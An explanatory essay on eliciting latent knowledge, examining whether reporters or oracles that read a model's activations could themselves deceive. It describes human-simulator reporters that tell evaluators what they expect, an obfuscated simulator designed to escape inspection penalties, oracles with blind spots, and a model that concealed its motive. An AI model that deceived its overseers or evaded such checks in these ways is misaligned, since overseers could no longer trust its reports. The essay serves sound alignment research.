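A commenter on *Limits of asking ELK if models are deceptive* called the approach circular, because assuming that someone has solved ELK already assumes that they can train reporters they know aren't deceptive. The commenter expected this to take the same insights as training a predictor that isn't deceptive, in which case people might as well apply them to the predictor. Otherwise, the commenter wrote, "we'd need reporter reporters soon enough", and even many layers of reporters would only test a predictor for deception, without providing a way to train an honest one.

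The commenter conceded that the reporter's problem is simpler in one respect, since people need to avoid deception in only one type of model. It might also be simpler if each reader can be much smaller than the model it reads. If a reader needs 1% of the computation of its target, then a predictor that uses 10¹² operations needs a stack of readers that use 10¹⁰, 10⁸, 10⁶ and 10⁴, and people could probably study the last of these directly. Today's oracles are copies of their targets, so they are no smaller.

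Not every reporter that reasons starts the regress. Christiano and colleagues expected ordinary deduction to need no special treatment, since a translator that works for the language of the premises should also work for the conclusions. They thought the problem arises when a model builds a new model of its own, whose workings may be opaque. By that standard, six thousand comparisons need no more of a guarantee than six if someone can still read them, but a short computation in unfamiliar terms might need one.

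### Eliciting knowledge recursively

Christiano and colleagues discussed such cases in an appendix on learned optimizers, which are trained models that carry out a search or a learning process. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor detects some unusual objects in the room and quickly trains a small inner model to simulate how they collide. The inner model may contain information that appears nowhere else in the predictor. To report that information, the outer reporter has to obtain an inner reporter for the inner model, and it has to obtain a new one for each new situation.

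Christiano and colleagues called it a recursive case when an outer reporter trains an inner one, because the outer reporter would have to solve the whole elicitation problem again on a smaller scale. It might not do so, since careful elicitation is extra work and the outer reporter could get an equally low loss by training the inner reporter to answer as a human would. They named this failure the meta-human-simulator.

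One of their suggestions was imitative generalization, in which people train a model to find information that helps them answer questions, instead of training it to answer directly. Here that information would be where the inner model is and how to use it. People would then apply a trusted elicitation method to the inner model and train the outer reporter on the answers.

This puts people between the two levels, as the regress seems to require. But it needs a method that already works in the simple case, and the inner model must be in a form people can use. The last step also brings back the old ambiguity, because the outer reporter could learn either to repeat the elicitation or to predict the answers people usually get from it.

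They also suggested that the reporter could supply a certificate with each answer, meaning evidence that the answer is good. For example, the certificate could demonstrate that the answer came from the fastest function that does well on the training questions. They also suggested that a good method might carry over to the inner model unchanged. They didn't find this especially plausible for the methods they had, but thought it a reason to prefer methods that would carry over.

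Christiano and colleagues did not mean any of this as a solution. They had very little idea how hard the recursive case would be, and put it aside until they understood the simple one. They thought the methods they would use in an emergency would almost certainly fail on large models that contain learned optimizers.

Another approach, proposed by several entrants to ARC's contest, is to train a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and favour small changes from one reporter to the next. The first predictor might be so simple that direct translation is the easiest way for its reporter to answer. If staying honest then takes only a small update at each stage, the final reporter could still be honest.

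The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of modelling the world. For example, a model of Conway's Game of Life that tracks cells may begin to track moving objects as well. The honest reporter then needs a new dictionary to translate the new method, even if the predictor gives that method little weight at first. If a human simulator is simpler than that dictionary, training will add the simulator for the new method and keep the translator for the old one. The reporter would then be honest or dishonest depending on how the predictor stored a fact.

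### A human simulator in disguise

Inspecting the reporter might stop the regress. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, so some contest entrants proposed looking for one. They suggested training another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, or measuring how much they had to alter the reporter before it predicted human behaviour well. Training would penalize any reporter that made it easy to get these predictions.

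ARC's counterexample is a deliberately obfuscated human simulator. For any program, there are more complicated programs that give the same outputs but are much harder to understand or adapt. Cryptographers have studied extreme versions, in which someone who has the code can do little more with it than run it. ARC thought much simpler obfuscation would defeat the contest proposals. The obfuscated simulator would give the same answers as the original, but nobody could easily turn it into a predictor of human behaviour, so it would escape the penalty.

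A computation penalty might not prevent this either. Suppose the plain simulator needs 10⁹ operations, the direct translator needs 10¹², and the disguise makes the simulator 100 times slower. The disguised simulator then needs 10¹¹ operations, still a tenth as many as the translator.

This counterexample shows that such a reporter could exist and win under these penalties, but not that training would find it. It is most worrying when the inspection is part of training, because training then favours whatever escapes it. In the blind-spot study, nothing had rewarded the oracles for hiding a word from probes, and the probes worked. But the researchers already knew the five words and had labelled examples of each. An auditor who doesn't know what an oracle is leaving out can't train the same probe.

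Another problem with interpretation is that a reporter can effectively make up the structure that inspectors hope to find. Christiano and colleagues warned that this can happen when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of a model's internals. The inspectors then need a rule for choosing between interpretations, and finding one is much the same problem as choosing an honest reporter.

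### Reporters with less ability or fewer aims

The simplest reply to the regress is to use a reporter that is too small to scheme, such as a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum. A linear probe can still track the wrong thing, as a truth probe does if it learns to follow the expected answer, but people can study that failure without having to consider whether the probe is deceiving them.

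Recent results suggest that useful readers can be smaller than their targets. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a reader built from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B did better than readers built from the targets, which included a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The reader produces text, and a separate model with fixed weights uses it to answer questions. This arrangement is attractive because people can read that text. But recovering what a text said doesn't require drawing conclusions from it, and a 4-billion-parameter model can still do some reasoning. The regress argument concerns questions that take a lot of reasoning, which a reporter too small to scheme may be unable to answer.

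Another reply is that a reporter trained only to answer questions truthfully has no reason to develop any other goal. Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of LawZero, defends an ambitious version of this idea. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he proposed "Scientist AI", a way to build powerful systems around honesty, uncertainty and modelling what is true, rather than pleasing people.

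Friedl and colleagues state that their impossibility results apply to systems like Scientist AI even though these aren't agents. Their example is a model trained on an engineer's judgments to label code as correct or incorrect. Even if every training label is right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would decide, and will then approve code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The model has only one task and needs no hidden aim to make this mistake. Their theorem doesn't rule out a training method that favours honest systems for some other reason, so it challenges Bengio's approach but doesn't refute it.

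Narrow training makes an unwilling reporter less likely because the reporter has less to gain from withholding an answer. But current oracles start as general language models and are narrowly trained afterwards, so they may keep other habits from before. And the oracles with blind spots had been trained only to answer questions from activations.

### Checking answers by other means

People don't need to trust a reporter if they can check what it tells them. Suppose a reporter breaks the cipher on the thief's note and hands over the key. Anyone can decrypt the note and see whether it makes sense, however much computation the reporter used and whatever its motives were. (This only establishes what the note says. The predictor may still have had no idea.)

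*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* recommends something similar for models that describe their own workings. Their explanations are quick to obtain, but in high-stakes cases people should always check them with more rigorous methods, such as experiments on the model's internals. A reporter's explanations then serve as leads, as the output of Anthropic's autoencoder did when it pointed researchers towards faulty training examples in Russian.

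One could install extra cameras, microphones or seismographs in the SmartVault and never ask the predictor to forecast their readings. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes possible situations in which this would fail, without claiming that they are likely. A good enough replica of the diamond might fool the extra sensors as well as the original ones. Christiano and colleagues also suggested training some reporters on data that the predictor had never seen, so that it would be less sure what the evaluators could detect.

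If people check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% on the questions they can check, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But this bound doesn't apply to the questions they can't check, which are the ones a human simulator gets wrong.

### Comparing several reporters

An auditor who compared an ordinary oracle with one trained on the secretive model would have seen them disagree, which would have exposed the blind spots. The auditor could then have investigated further.

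How the auditor handles disagreement between oracles matters. Suppose three oracles each name the hidden word 35% of the time, independently of one another. At least two name it only 28% of the time, so requiring a majority does worse than using a single oracle. At least one names it 73% of the time, which is the advantage of the rule ARC would use in an emergency, where one alarm is enough. That rule suits a question such as "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" better than a request for a secret word, where three oracles may produce three wrong guesses.

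ARC had little hope for simply selecting reporters that agree. Agreement helps only if some of the reporters are already honest, and if training tends to produce human simulators, those simulators will agree with one another. Similarly, oracles trained on the same secretive model would probably miss the same things, so the 73% is optimistic.

Reporters built from different models should share fewer faults. Li and colleagues had little success training Ministral to read Llama 3, but the results with Qwen3-4B suggest that reading across model families can work well. Most reporters are still copies of the target, which makes the target's activations easier to interpret. But if the target censors a subject or hides a motive, the copy may start out doing the same.

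The blind-spot study doesn't test this, since all its oracles began as the original Qwen3-8B. Anthropic's audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 comes closer. Its decoder was a copy of a model that had learned to conceal its motive, and the decoder's explanations still helped the auditor in some cases, so a copy doesn't always hide what the copied model hides. To measure how often it does, researchers could start one oracle from the model that learned concealment and another from the same model before that training, train both on the same activations, and compare what they leave out.
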